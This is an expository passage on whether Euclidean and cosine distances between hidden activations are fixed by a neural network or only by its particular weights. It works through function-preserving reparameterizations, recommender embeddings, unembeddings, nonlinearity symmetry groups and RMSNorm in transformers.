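# Whether Euclidean and Cosine Distances Between Hidden Activations Are Fixed by the Neural Network

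## Distances between activations and what it would take for one to be privileged

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through intermediate lists of numbers called hidden activations. Two inputs produce two lists of the same length, so we can calculate the Euclidean distance between them. Researchers often use that distance to measure how similarly the network represents the inputs. For example, they take a short distance between the activations for "dog" and "wolf" as evidence that the network represents dogs and wolves as alike. But many changes to a network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, alter the distances between activations while leaving the output for every input unchanged. The distances may therefore be a property of the network, or only of one of the many sets of weights that can describe it.

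### Activations and the sites where they occur

A basic network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector x (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a further vector b, and applies a fixed function φ to every entry of the result:

h = φ(Wx + b)

The function φ is the layer's nonlinearity. One common choice, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The vector h is the activation for that input, and each entry is the value of one unit, or neuron. If the layer has 500 units, each input is mapped to a point in a 500-dimensional space with one axis per unit. A thousand inputs give a thousand points, and claims about a network's "geometry" are usually about the shape of this cloud of points.

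A network has activations at many places, including before and after φ, so an analyst has to specify the place, called a site here. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) call a site a "reading point" and show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the same change of weights can leave the activations at one site unchanged while distorting those at another.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have several such sites. Text enters the model as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it through one weight matrix and adds its result back through another, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the token's starting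 vector and everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

MLP layers and attention layers alternate, each reading from the stream and writing back to it. An MLP layer is a layer of the kind described above, with a second weight matrix that maps its result back to the stream. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes three shorter vectors, often 64 or 128 entries long, called the query, key and value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much of the other position's value the head brings over. To compute the dot product, the head multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

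Before a layer takes its input from the residual stream, a normalization layer rescales the vector to a standard size. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) trains a model with a version of RMSNorm that computes αx/RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d) and α is a single learned number. Every output vector therefore has the same length. LayerNorm, an older design, first subtracts the mean of the entries and learns a separate scale for each entry.

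The model ends with the unembedding, which has one vector for each possible next token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model as giving token y after text x a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of y. The output therefore depends on these vectors only through their inner products.

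### Distance, cosine and the matrix G

The Euclidean distance between two activations u and v is

d(u, v) = √((u₁ − v₁)² + … + (u_n − v_n)²)

and their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = uᵀv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where uᵀv is the dot product and ‖u‖ = √(uᵀu) is the length of u. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It depends on direction alone, whereas Euclidean distance depends on length as well. For vectors of length 1 the two measures always rank pairs in the same order, because then d(u, v)² = 2 − 2cos(u, v). Call either of them a raw distance when an analyst computes it on activations as stored, with no correction.

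In mathematics, a metric is a rule that assigns a distance to each pair of points and meets three conditions. The distance is zero from a point to itself and positive between different points, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Cosine distance, 1 − cos(u, v), fails the first condition because two vectors of different lengths in the same direction are at distance zero. It also fails the third. For directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two short steps add up to about 0.59, while the direct step is 1. The angle itself does satisfy the third condition, and people in the field call cosine distance a metric anyway. This loose usage does little harm, because the problem with raw distances is not whether they meet these conditions.

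It lies in the dot product, on which both formulas rest. The dot product is one case of an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that has the general form

uᵀGv

where G is a symmetric matrix for which uᵀGu is positive whenever u is not zero. Each such G gives lengths, distances and cosines of its own; the distance, for example, is √((u − v)ᵀG(u − v)). The usual formulas set G to the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and because the identity drops out of the notation, nobody sees that a choice has taken place. It is a substantive choice. The diagonal of G says how much a difference of 1 in each unit counts, and the other entries say how far differences in two units reinforce or offset each other. With the identity, a difference of 1 in any unit counts exactly as much as a difference of 1 in any other. Nothing in the bare idea of a list of numbers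 supports that, and as Yao and colleagues put it in their mathematical preliminaries, lengths and angles are not intrinsic to a vector space alone.

The choice of G can change which of two points is nearer to a third. Let p = (2, 1), q = (4, 1) and r = (2, 2). If G is the identity, p is at distance 2 from q and 1 from r, so r is nearer. Now let G be diagonal with entries 1 and 9, so that a difference in the second unit counts three times as much. The distance from p to q is still 2, but the distance from p to r is now 3, so q is nearer. The cosine ranking also reverses, but in the opposite direction. With the identity, p is more similar to q (0.98, against 0.95 for r), and with the new G it is more similar to r (0.96, against 0.94 for q).

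Choosing G is equivalent to choosing coordinates. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, shows that multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix D and then taking dot products gives uᵀDᵀDv, which is the inner product of the original activations with G = DᵀD. Conversely, *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural representation* (2025) shows that every admissible G can be factored as RᵀR, so replacing each activation u with Ru turns uᵀGv into a plain dot product. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, replace the identity with a G derived from the activations, arguing that the Euclidean product misses part of the geometry the activations induce. G can also vary from point to point, as the scale of a flat map of the Earth does.

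### Changes of weights that change no output

A function-preserving reparameterization changes a network's weights in a way that alters its activations but not its output for any input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives an example with word embeddings, where a table holds one vector h for each word and a weight matrix W multiplies that vector. If every vector in the table is multiplied by an invertible matrix M, and W is replaced by WM⁻¹, the next layer receives WM⁻¹Mh = Wh, as before.

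Such changes come in families, and the word for a family of the right kind is "group": a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each member, and the result of carrying out any two in a row. The rotations of a plane about a point are a group. A quantity is invariant under a group if no member changes it, as the distance between two points is invariant under rotation. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, sort the transformations that matter for activations by what they preserve:

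| Transformation, applied to all activations alike | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reordering the units | same | same |
| Rotation or reflection | same | same |
| Multiplication by one positive number a | a times as large | same |
| Addition of one fixed vector | same | changes in general |
| Any invertible matrix | changes in general | changes in general |

The symmetry group of a site is the set of all transformations of its activations that function-preserving reparameterizations can produce within a fixed architecture. For the word embeddings above, it contains every invertible matrix, so neither raw distance is invariant. At other sites the group may be much smaller, because a nonlinearity or a normalization layer can prevent the later weights from undoing a transformation. The larger the group, the fewer quantities are invariant under it. Yao and colleagues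 conclude that if a quantity takes different values on two settings of the weights that compute the same function, it is not a property of that function. Such a quantity may still be a property of the weights.

### Privileged axes and privileged distances

A metric is privileged if the network fixes it, so that an analyst who chose another would get something about the network wrong. Multiplying every distance by the same factor hardly matters, because it doesn't change which of two activations is nearer to a third. Stretching the space along one direction can change this, just as stretching a map north to south can change which town is nearer.

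A metric fixed by the function must be invariant under the symmetry group, but invariance is not sufficient. If the symmetry group at some site contained only the identity, every metric there would be invariant, including one that weighted a single unit a million times more heavily than the others. Selecting one metric would then require a further criterion.

Researchers apply the word "privileged" much more often to a basis, meaning a set of axes, than to a distance. For Elhage and colleagues in the superposition paper, a basis is privileged when something about the architecture, such as a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately, sets the unit axes apart and makes features of the input more likely to line up with them, though the features need not do so. More recent papers use the term more broadly. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) applies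 it to a single direction, the unembedding vector of the token the model currently predicts. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) distinguish two further senses, in which an axis is privileged because it recurs in independently trained systems or because it matches an interpretable property such as grammatical number.

None of these senses determines a metric, because axes can be special even if no scale along them is. If a network singles out two axes, they remain special in the same way after someone doubles all the values along one of them, but the distances change. A Euclidean metric does not determine special axes either, because a rotation preserves every Euclidean distance but can move the axes. Elhage and colleagues multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to a transformer's residual stream by a random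 rotation or its inverse. The test loss, initially about 3.02, barely changed. So that model's function singles out no axes in the stream. This result is compatible with a privileged Euclidean metric there, but does not establish one.

De Varda and colleagues found evidence about axes that could easily be mistaken for evidence about distances. They ran 627 sentences through 12 language models, matched each unit of one model to the best-correlated unit of another, and measured the correlation of the matched pairs on sentences held out from the matching. The average was 0.27. When they first rotated one model's activations at random, it fell to 0.25, with a small drop in all 12 pairs of models they compared. The rotation preserved every distance, so the drop is evidence only about the axes. The original score also gives no information about scale, because multiplying a unit's activations by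 a positive constant doesn't change their correlation with another unit's. De Varda and colleagues call the axes of these models "partially canonical", which leaves G undetermined.

### Why the choice is disputed

Researchers draw substantial conclusions from raw distances. They use them to compare models, as Murphy and Brostow (2026) do in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, which tabulates the cosines between 1,456 words in each of 23 language models. In late layers, the tables of activation cosines from different model families agree at 0.76, on a scale where unrelated tables score about 0 and proportional ones score 1. They also note that an invertible change of coordinates, absorbed by later layers, preserves a network's function but generally changes these angles. Researchers also use distances to explain what a network represents. According to You (2025), in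 *Semantics at an Angle*, cosine similarity was adopted from document retrieval, where it was used in the 1970s to keep long documents from seeming remote because of their length, and it has since become the default measure of closeness in meaning. In some philosophy of mind, the distances are a candidate for a system's space of qualities, the structure of similarities that is supposed to make a shade of red the shade it is. A conventional choice of G can be acceptable in a practical measure, but it is harder to see how what an experience is like could depend on such a choice.

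There are five main views on what fixes a metric on activations. The most sceptical is that nothing does, and that raw distances are artefacts of how the network is stored. A second is that the architecture fixes it, at least at sites where nonlinearities and normalization layers restrict the changes that later weights can undo. A third is that training does, because it results in one set of weights out of all those that compute the same function. A fourth is that the outputs do, so two activations are close when swapping one for the other would change the network's output little. The fifth is that the metric depends on the analyst's question, so one network can have several good metrics.

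## The case that raw distances are arbitrary

The sceptical view rests on a short argument:

1. If a quantity takes different values on two settings of the weights that compute the same function, it is not a property of that function.
2. The Euclidean and cosine distances between activations take different values on such settings.
3. Therefore neither distance is a property of the function that the network computes.

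The first premise, which Yao and colleagues also adopt, is close to a definition. The second is a claim about networks, and one worked example is enough to establish it for a given site. A sceptic who concludes that the *network* fixes no distance needs a further premise, that two settings of the weights with the same outputs are the same network. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the original argument and still hold that the distances belong to one particular set of weights. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, takes roughly this position about a distance calculated from the covariances of activations. Krishnagopal interprets it as geometry in the coordinates that the network has during training, rather than as something that all equivalent networks share.

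### A precedent in the study of training

The same argument had succeeded earlier in a dispute about why trained networks work on new data. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures the network's errors, until the weights are near a minimum. Many researchers thought networks generalize better from flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, than from sharp ones. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that sharpness depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights one measures.

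Dinh and colleagues relied mainly on the fact that ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive number α. In a network with two layers of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, we can therefore multiply θ₁ by α and divide θ₂ by α without changing the output for any input. But the curvature of the loss falls by a factor of α² along directions in θ₁ and rises by the same factor along directions in θ₂, so with α = 10 the loss curves 100 times as strongly in the second layer's weights. They could make any minimum with some curvature as sharp as they liked without changing how well the network generalized. When they measured flatness by the volume of the surrounding region of nearly constant loss, every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers was infinitely flat.

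*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) reports that the earlier paper led researchers to develop measures of sharpness that reparameterization leaves unchanged, such as relative flatness and the Fisher-Rao norm. So showing that reparameterization changes one measure doesn't rule out a better measure that it leaves unchanged.

Mason-Williams and colleagues use the strategy themselves, against metrics that grade a trained layer by its weight matrix alone. Scaling one layer up and the next one down can make most of these metrics arbitrarily large or small. One metric, an exponent that describes the distribution of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, is unaffected because it depends only on their ratios. But when they reset certain layers to their initial values, this exponent moved far outside its supposedly good range, even though the networks stayed accurate.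 A quantity can be invariant under one family of changes but not another, so a defender of raw distances has to consider every change that doesn't affect the outputs.

### A network with two units

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output. Each unit copies one input, and the output adds up the units:

f(x) = 1·ReLU(x₁) + 1·ReLU(x₂)

Three inputs produce the activations a = (2, 1), b = (1, 2) and c = (4, 1). The outputs are 3, 3 and 5.

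Is b or c more similar to a? The Euclidean distances are

d(a, b) = √((2 − 1)² + (1 − 2)²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

d(a, c) = √((2 − 4)² + (1 − 1)²) = 2

so b is nearer. The cosines are

cos(a, b) = (2·1 + 1·2) / (√5·√5) = 0.80

cos(a, c) = (2·4 + 1·1) / (√5·√17) ≈ 0.976

so by this measure c is more similar. The two measures disagree because c points in nearly the same direction as a but is almost twice as long.

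Now multiply the incoming weight of unit 2 by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

f(x) = 1·ReLU(x₁) + 0.1·ReLU(10x₂)

This is the same function for every possible input, and the three outputs are still 3, 3 and 5. The activations are now a = (2, 10), b = (1, 20) and c = (4, 10), which gives

d(a, b) = √(1² + 10²) ≈ 10.05

d(a, c) = 2

cos(a, b) = (2·1 + 10·20) / (√104·√401) ≈ 0.989

cos(a, c) = (2·4 + 10·10) / (√104·√116) ≈ 0.983

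Euclidean distance now puts c nearer to a, and cosine similarity puts b nearer, so both answers have reversed. We would get the same result by keeping the original activations and replacing the identity matrix in the inner product with the diagonal matrix G with diagonal entries 1 and 100.

Any positive number s can replace the factor of 10. If we multiply unit 2 by s and divide its outgoing weight by s, the distance from a to b is √(1 + s²) and the distance from a to c is always 2. So b is nearer in Euclidean distance when s is below √3, or about 1.73, and more similar by cosine when s is above √20, or about 4.47. Between these values both measures favour c, and no value of s makes both favour b. An analyst who found that the two measures agreed would therefore have learned only about s, not about the function.

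The network with s = 1 looks like the real one, and the others look like distorted copies, only because the example began with s = 1. If the stored weights had been 10 and 0.1 from the start, the version with two equal weights would have looked distorted.

### Which transformations change which distance

Output weights can also compensate for transformations of the activations other than rescaling one unit. The table shows some of these applied to the same three points. In every row, the output weights in the second column give the original outputs of 3, 3 and 5.

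| New activation for (x, y) | Output weights | d(a, b), d(a, c) | cos(a, b), cos(a, c) | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: (x, y) | 1, 1 | 1.41, 2 | 0.800, 0.976 | |
| Rotation by 90 degrees: (−y, x) | −1, 1 | 1.41, 2 | 0.800, 0.976 | Neither |
| Uniform scaling: (10x, 10y) | 0.1, 0.1 | 14.14, 20 | 0.800, 0.976 | Euclidean only |
| Translation: (x, y + 3) | 1, 1, then subtract 3 | 1.41, 2 | 0.965, 0.949 | Cosine only |
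| Unequal rescaling: (x, 10y) | 1, 0.1 | 10.05, 2 | 0.989, 0.983 | Both |
| General invertible map: (x + 3y, y) | 1, −2 | 2.24, 2 | 0.997, 0.998 | Both |

Uniform scaling preserves the order of the distances, but translation can change the order of cosine similarities. Adding 3 to the second unit makes b more similar to a than c is, although the three points have not moved relative to each other. This happens because cosine similarity measures angles at the origin, and the translation moves the points away from it.

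Rotating hidden activations changes the numbers in them but not the Euclidean or cosine distances between them. This is easy to get wrong because rotation is often the first example given of how equivalent networks can differ. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026), for instance, notes that the activations of two equivalent networks can differ by an orthogonal change of basis (a rotation or reflection) "or worse", and infers that any method built on distances between activations depends on arbitrary conventions about weights. The conclusion is correct, but it follows only from the changes covered by "or worse", because orthogonal changes preserve both distances.

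Rotating one network's activations can change what a single unit responds to. It also changes the distance between an activation from that network and one from another network, if we subtract them entry by entry. But it doesn't change the Euclidean or cosine distances between activations within the same network, so the case that those distances are arbitrary has to rely on translation, unequal rescaling and the more general maps.

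### Item embeddings in recommender systems

Much of the recent discussion goes back to *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024), which studies a simple linear model for recommendations. The matrix X records which items, such as films, each user has consumed, with one row per user and one column per item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where A and B each have one row of k numbers per item. The rows of B are the item embeddings, the rows of XA are the user embeddings, and the predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their embeddings. After training, people commonly use the cosine between two item embeddings to measure how similar the items are.

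Steck and colleagues compare two training objectives. Both minimize the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on large values, with a number λ that sets the strength of the penalty:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The first objective depends on A and B only through their product ABᵀ. For any invertible diagonal matrix D, replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves this product unchanged, since ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ. The loss and predictions stay the same, but the replacement rescales the coordinates of the item embeddings, which changes their cosines. The second objective penalizes A and B separately, and its solution is unique up to rotation, so its cosines are well defined.

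D has its most striking effect in a model with k as large as the number of items. The best product then has the form ABᵀ = VSVᵀ, where S is diagonal and the columns of V have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The objective does not determine how to divide S between A and B, and the division does not change the model's predictions. If all of S goes to A, then B = V. The rows of V are also at right angles, so the cosine between any two different items is zero, and by this measure no film is similar to any other. If all of S goes to B instead, the cosines between items are generally not zero, and the cosines between users equal those of the raw data.

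Even when the cosine between any two different items is zero, ranking the items by their cosine with a given user's embedding gives exactly the same order as ranking them by predicted score. So cosines in the same space can agree with the model's predictions for a user and an item, yet be useless for comparing two items.

For smaller k, Steck and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew the true similarities. They randomly assigned 1,000 items to five clusters, generated choices for 20,000 users who had preferences among the clusters, and trained embeddings with k = 50. Under the objective that leaves D free, three reasonable choices of D gave very different patterns of similarity between items. They had no good measure of semantic similarity and judged the results by eye, so the simulation illustrates the problem but doesn't measure its size. They also tested only linear models, although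 they expected similar or larger problems in deep networks.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result and attributes it to the training objective. Bouhsine argues that if training forces every item embedding to have length 1, rescaling the coordinates would break that constraint, so D is no longer free. This is often correct, but the proof does not account for the possibility that a stretch along one axis offsets a squeeze along another. For example, two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 moves them to about (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine is now 0.5.

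Such coincidences become harder to arrange with more items, but ruling them out takes many items. The predictions depend only on ABᵀ, so the model allows any invertible matrix in place of D, and the corresponding G has k(k + 1)/2 independent entries. Fixing the length of one item gives one linear equation in those entries. With k = 50 there are 1,275 entries, so the 1,000 items in the simulation would not have been enough to determine the cosines even if every embedding had length 1. Normalizing the embeddings on both sides of the dot product is a much stronger constraint when one side comes from an unlimited supply of inputs, as in models that match images with captions.

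The dot product of a user embedding and an item embedding stays the same when the first is multiplied by D and the second by D⁻¹. Two item embeddings are both multiplied by D⁻¹, so their dot product generally changes. A model that predicts only user-item scores therefore does not determine the similarity of two items. Bouhsine also illustrates the problem incorrectly, with D acting on two item embeddings and leaving their dot product unchanged.

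### Unembeddings in classifiers and language models

A related result applies to current language models. In these models, the probability of token y is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the unembedding. Dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1. Image classifiers commonly use the same rule, called softmax, with labels in place of tokens. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, considers adding one fixed vector v to every unembedding. This multiplies every token's exponential by the same factor, exp(λ(x)ᵀv), which cancels in the division, so every probability stays the same for every input.

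The cosines do change. For any two different unembeddings p and q, adding v = −(p + q)/2 moves their midpoint to the origin, so the shifted vectors point in opposite directions and have cosine −1. Adding v = −p + (q − p)/2 instead moves them to (q − p)/2 and 3(q − p)/2, which point the same way and have cosine 1. In one of Nielsen's examples, p = (1, 0.5) and q = (0.5, 1), with cosine 0.8. The first shift gives (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), and the second gives (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.75, 0.75). Three models with the same probabilities therefore have cosines of 0.8, −1 and 1 for the same two labels. If "dog" and "cat" have a cosine of 0.95 in some language model, that number alone is not evidence that the model gives the two words similar probabilities.

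We can remove this freedom by subtracting the average unembedding from each one, but the cosines may still not match the model's behaviour. Nielsen constructs a classifier with five labels whose unembeddings average to zero. Two of the labels have a cosine of 0.8 but can never tie for the highest probability, because a third label between them always has a higher probability when they tie. Two others can tie for the highest probability even though their cosine is about −0.6.

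Some classifiers use a sigmoid rule, which decides separately for each label whether it applies, so one photograph can receive both "beach" and "dog". In a later version of the work, *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, Nielsen and Grivas (2026) prove that for these classifiers the cosines between all pairs of unembeddings determine which combinations of labels are possible. A fixed vector added to every unembedding no longer cancels, because the sign of each dot product decides whether the label applies. For softmax classifiers, which rank the labels, the possible rankings depend instead on the cosines between all the *differences* of unembeddings.

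A quantity can carry information about a function without being a property of it. In a sigmoid classifier, the cosines between unembeddings determine which combinations of labels are possible. But we could apply an invertible matrix to all the unembeddings and compensate in the final activations, which would change the cosines and leave the possible combinations the same. Sceptics who call raw distances arbitrary are right that other values would have served the function equally well, but the values we have may still be evidence about it.

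Unembeddings are weights, not activations, and Nielsen does not extend the result about translation to activations, because adding a fixed vector to every final activation changes a softmax model's probabilities. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) considers models in which the final activations span the whole space, as do the differences between unembeddings. If two such models have equal probabilities, their final activations can differ by any invertible linear map, but in no other way. Such a map can change both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, as the last row of the table shows.

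### How far the distances can move

In the two-unit network, rescaling can raise cos(a, b) from 0.80 to any value below 1, but it cannot lower it, because s = 1 happens to give the minimum. Extra units remove this limit. For example, a third unit that computes ReLU(100x₁ − 100x₂) and has an outgoing weight of zero takes the values 100, 0 and 300 on the three inputs. Adding it leaves the outputs at 3, 3 and 5, but lowers cos(a, b) to 0.02 and raises cos(a, c) above 0.999.

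An analyst could reasonably leave out a unit with no outgoing weight, because it plays no part in the network. But that rule would not exclude two identical units with outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Together they also contribute nothing, although removing either one alone would change the output.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study weight changes in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They show that these changes affect activations in three ways, by adding, duplicating and rescaling units. They then correlate the table of dot products between the activations for all pairs of inputs with a reference table. Given enough units, the weight changes can bring this correlation as close as we like to 1 or −1, for any reference table and whatever function the network computes.

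The result requires the inputs to be linearly independent after we append a constant 1 to each. This is normally the case when the number of inputs is at most one more than the number of values in each input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an experiment with a few hundred photographs would usually meet this condition. With P inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum for the function are sufficient, but this number grows quickly, from 44 for ten images to 4,949 for a hundred.

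This matters for a common method in neuroscience, in which researchers show the same images to a person and a network, make a table of similarities for each, and treat a high correlation between the tables as evidence that the two process images in similar ways. If Theiss and colleagues are right, a wide enough network's table could have an almost perfect positive or negative correlation with the brain's without any change in the network's outputs. Their theorem covers all possible settings of the weights, however, and does not imply that training would ever produce the extreme ones.

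### Experiments on trained networks

Armenta tested how much distances change under random transformations, rather than ones chosen to change them, in three trained image classifiers: ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. Armenta multiplied units by random factors between 0 and 2 and adjusted the later weights to compensate, which left the outputs essentially identical, then compared the activations just before the final layer for 25,000 images. Over 50 random draws, the rank correlation between the old and new tables of distances averaged 0.84 for ResNet-152, 0.91 for DenseNet-121 and 0.96 for GoogLeNet.

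The rescaling changed the distances but preserved most of their order, probably in part because of averaging. A squared Euclidean distance at this site is a sum over a thousand or more units, so random factors that enlarge some terms and shrink others partly offset each other. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, since ResNet-152 has twice as many units there as the other two networks but the lowest correlation. A few units with large values may dominate its distances. The result gives defenders of raw distances some support, because a rough ordering of similarities can be robust to random rescaling even if no exact distance is. But a sceptic can ask why random factors between 0 and 2 should be the relevant ones, when a wider range would have disrupted the order more and still left the outputs unchanged.

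Cain ran a similar test with more general transformations, multiplying the hidden activations of a trained network by an invertible matrix D and the weights of the final classifier by D⁻¹. For a small network trained on images of handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, and the scores behind them moved by at most about 0.000015, which is rounding error. The cosine between two activations changed by 0.133 on average. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the average change was 0.050.

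Cain also checked whether each activation kept the same ten nearest neighbours by cosine. The Jaccard overlap, the number of neighbours in both lists divided by the number in at least one, was 0.721 for the digits and 0.723 for CIFAR-10. If two lists of ten share m neighbours, they contain 20 − m distinct neighbours in total, so the overlap is m/(20 − m). An overlap of 0.72 gives m ≈ 8.4, so about 16% of the neighbours changed on average. The paper gives the change for the digits as roughly 28%, which is too high.

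How much the cosines and nearest neighbours change depends on how unevenly D stretches the space. Cain tested this on CIFAR-10 by varying the condition number κ, the ratio of D's largest stretch to its smallest. At κ = 1, D is a rotation or reflection, so the cosines stayed the same. At κ = 20, the average cosine changed by about 0.08 and the overlap fell to 0.63, which means roughly 7.7 of ten neighbours remained. The single nearest neighbour was less stable, changing for 37% of the images. A conclusion about broad groups of similar images might therefore survive a change that would overturn a claim about which image is most similar to a given one.

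These experiments show that a linear classifier can work equally well from activations with quite different distances, but not that the original layer could have produced those activations. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, while a general matrix D makes some activations negative, as the rotation in the table turned a = (2, 1) into (−1, 2). Even when all the results are positive, D mixes the units, and one ReLU unit generally can't compute a weighted sum of two ReLUs. Cain's modified network therefore has an additional linear step between the hidden layer and the classifier. If we hold the architecture fixed, fewer transformations are available, and at some sites they may be too few to change the distances.

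## The case that the architecture fixes a metric at some sites

A defender of raw distances can reply that the sceptic allows too many transformations. In a fixed architecture, the later weights can undo only some changes to the activations. At some sites, every change they can undo leaves the cosines the same, so the sceptic's argument doesn't apply to cosine there.

### After a nonlinearity

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes later weights can undo after a nonlinearity φ. Suppose we multiply the numbers going into φ by an invertible matrix A. Later weights can compensate if this has the same effect as multiplying the numbers coming out of φ by some invertible matrix B:

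φ(Az) = Bφ(z) for every z

The matrices A for which such a B exists form the *intertwiner group* of φ. For any A in this group, replacing the layer's weights W and bias b with AW and Ab turns each activation h into Bh. If we also multiply the next layer's weights by B⁻¹ on the right, the network's output stays the same for every input.

If φ is the identity function, the group contains every invertible matrix. For ReLU, it contains only the matrices that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. To see why mixing two units fails, suppose a new unit receives z₁ + z₂. Its activation, ReLU(z₁ + z₂), would have to be a fixed weighted sum of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂). At z = (1, 0) and z = (0, 1), the new unit's activation is 1, so both weights must be 1. But at z = (1, −1), its activation is 0, while the weighted sum is 1.

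So ReLU excludes rotations, which preserve every distance, and allows unequal rescaling, which reversed both rankings in the two-unit network. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the group for ReLU consists of exactly the matrices that map the set of positive half-axes to itself. The architecture therefore fixes the axes and the positive direction along each, but not the scale.

They tested this on a small convolutional network trained to about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the inputs to one layer's ReLUs either by a random matrix from the group or by a random rotation. Then they froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for 50 more passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy with the matrices from the group than with the rotations. In a second experiment, they counted the units that matched a human concept in a ResNet-50 image classifier.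 The count fell as they rotated the activations away from the unit axes, but not in a version with no ReLU at that site. Both results support a privileged basis after a ReLU, but neither shows that the scale is fixed.

The sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, supports this case better. Multiplying its input by 10 cannot be offset by rescaling its output. For an input of 0 the output stays at 0.5, so the scaling factor would have to be 1, but for an input of 1 the output rises from 0.73 to almost 1. Godfrey and colleagues find that the sigmoid's group contains only reorderings of the units, which preserve both the raw Euclidean and cosine distances.

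That is slightly too favourable to cosine, because their definition allows only a matrix after φ. Since φ(−z) = 1 − φ(z), reversing the sign of a unit's incoming weights and bias turns its activation h into 1 − h. If the next layer has a bias, it can compensate by reversing the sign of the unit's outgoing weights and adjusting that bias. For activations (0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.9), doing this to both units gives (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1). The Euclidean distance is still 0.14, but the cosine falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The cosine would stay the same if angles were measured from the point where every unit is at 0.5.

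Language models mostly use other nonlinearities. GELU, a smoothed ReLU, curves over a range of fixed width, so later weights can't exactly undo a rescaling of its input. In a plain layer of GELU units, the only linear changes that preserve the network's output are reorderings of the units, which leave Euclidean and cosine distances between raw activations unchanged. But many recent models, including the Llama family, use gated layers, in which each unit multiplies a nonlinear function of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. Doubling the second sum doubles the unit's activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change, so the network doesn't fix any unit's scale, whatever the nonlinearity.

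Even where the architecture allows only reorderings of the units, many other measures are as invariant as Euclidean distance. One is city-block distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries. In the two-unit network, b and c are both at a city-block distance of 2 from a, but b is nearer in Euclidean distance.

### The residual stream with RMSNorm

The case for a fixed metric is strongest in the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm. Most versions of RMSNorm multiply each entry of the normalized vector by a learned gain, but the weights applied to the result can absorb the gains. Without the gains, a layer that takes the stream vector x as input receives √d·x/‖x‖, where d is the number of entries in x.

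Suppose we multiply everything that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings, by an invertible matrix M. The stream is the sum of these contributions, so every x becomes Mx, and the next layer receives √d·Mx/‖Mx‖. If we multiply that layer's weights by M⁻¹, the M in the numerator cancels and leaves √d·x/‖Mx‖. This matches the original √d·x/‖x‖ for every x, up to a constant that the weights can absorb, only if ‖Mx‖ is always the same multiple of ‖x‖. M must then be a rotation or reflection multiplied by a single number.

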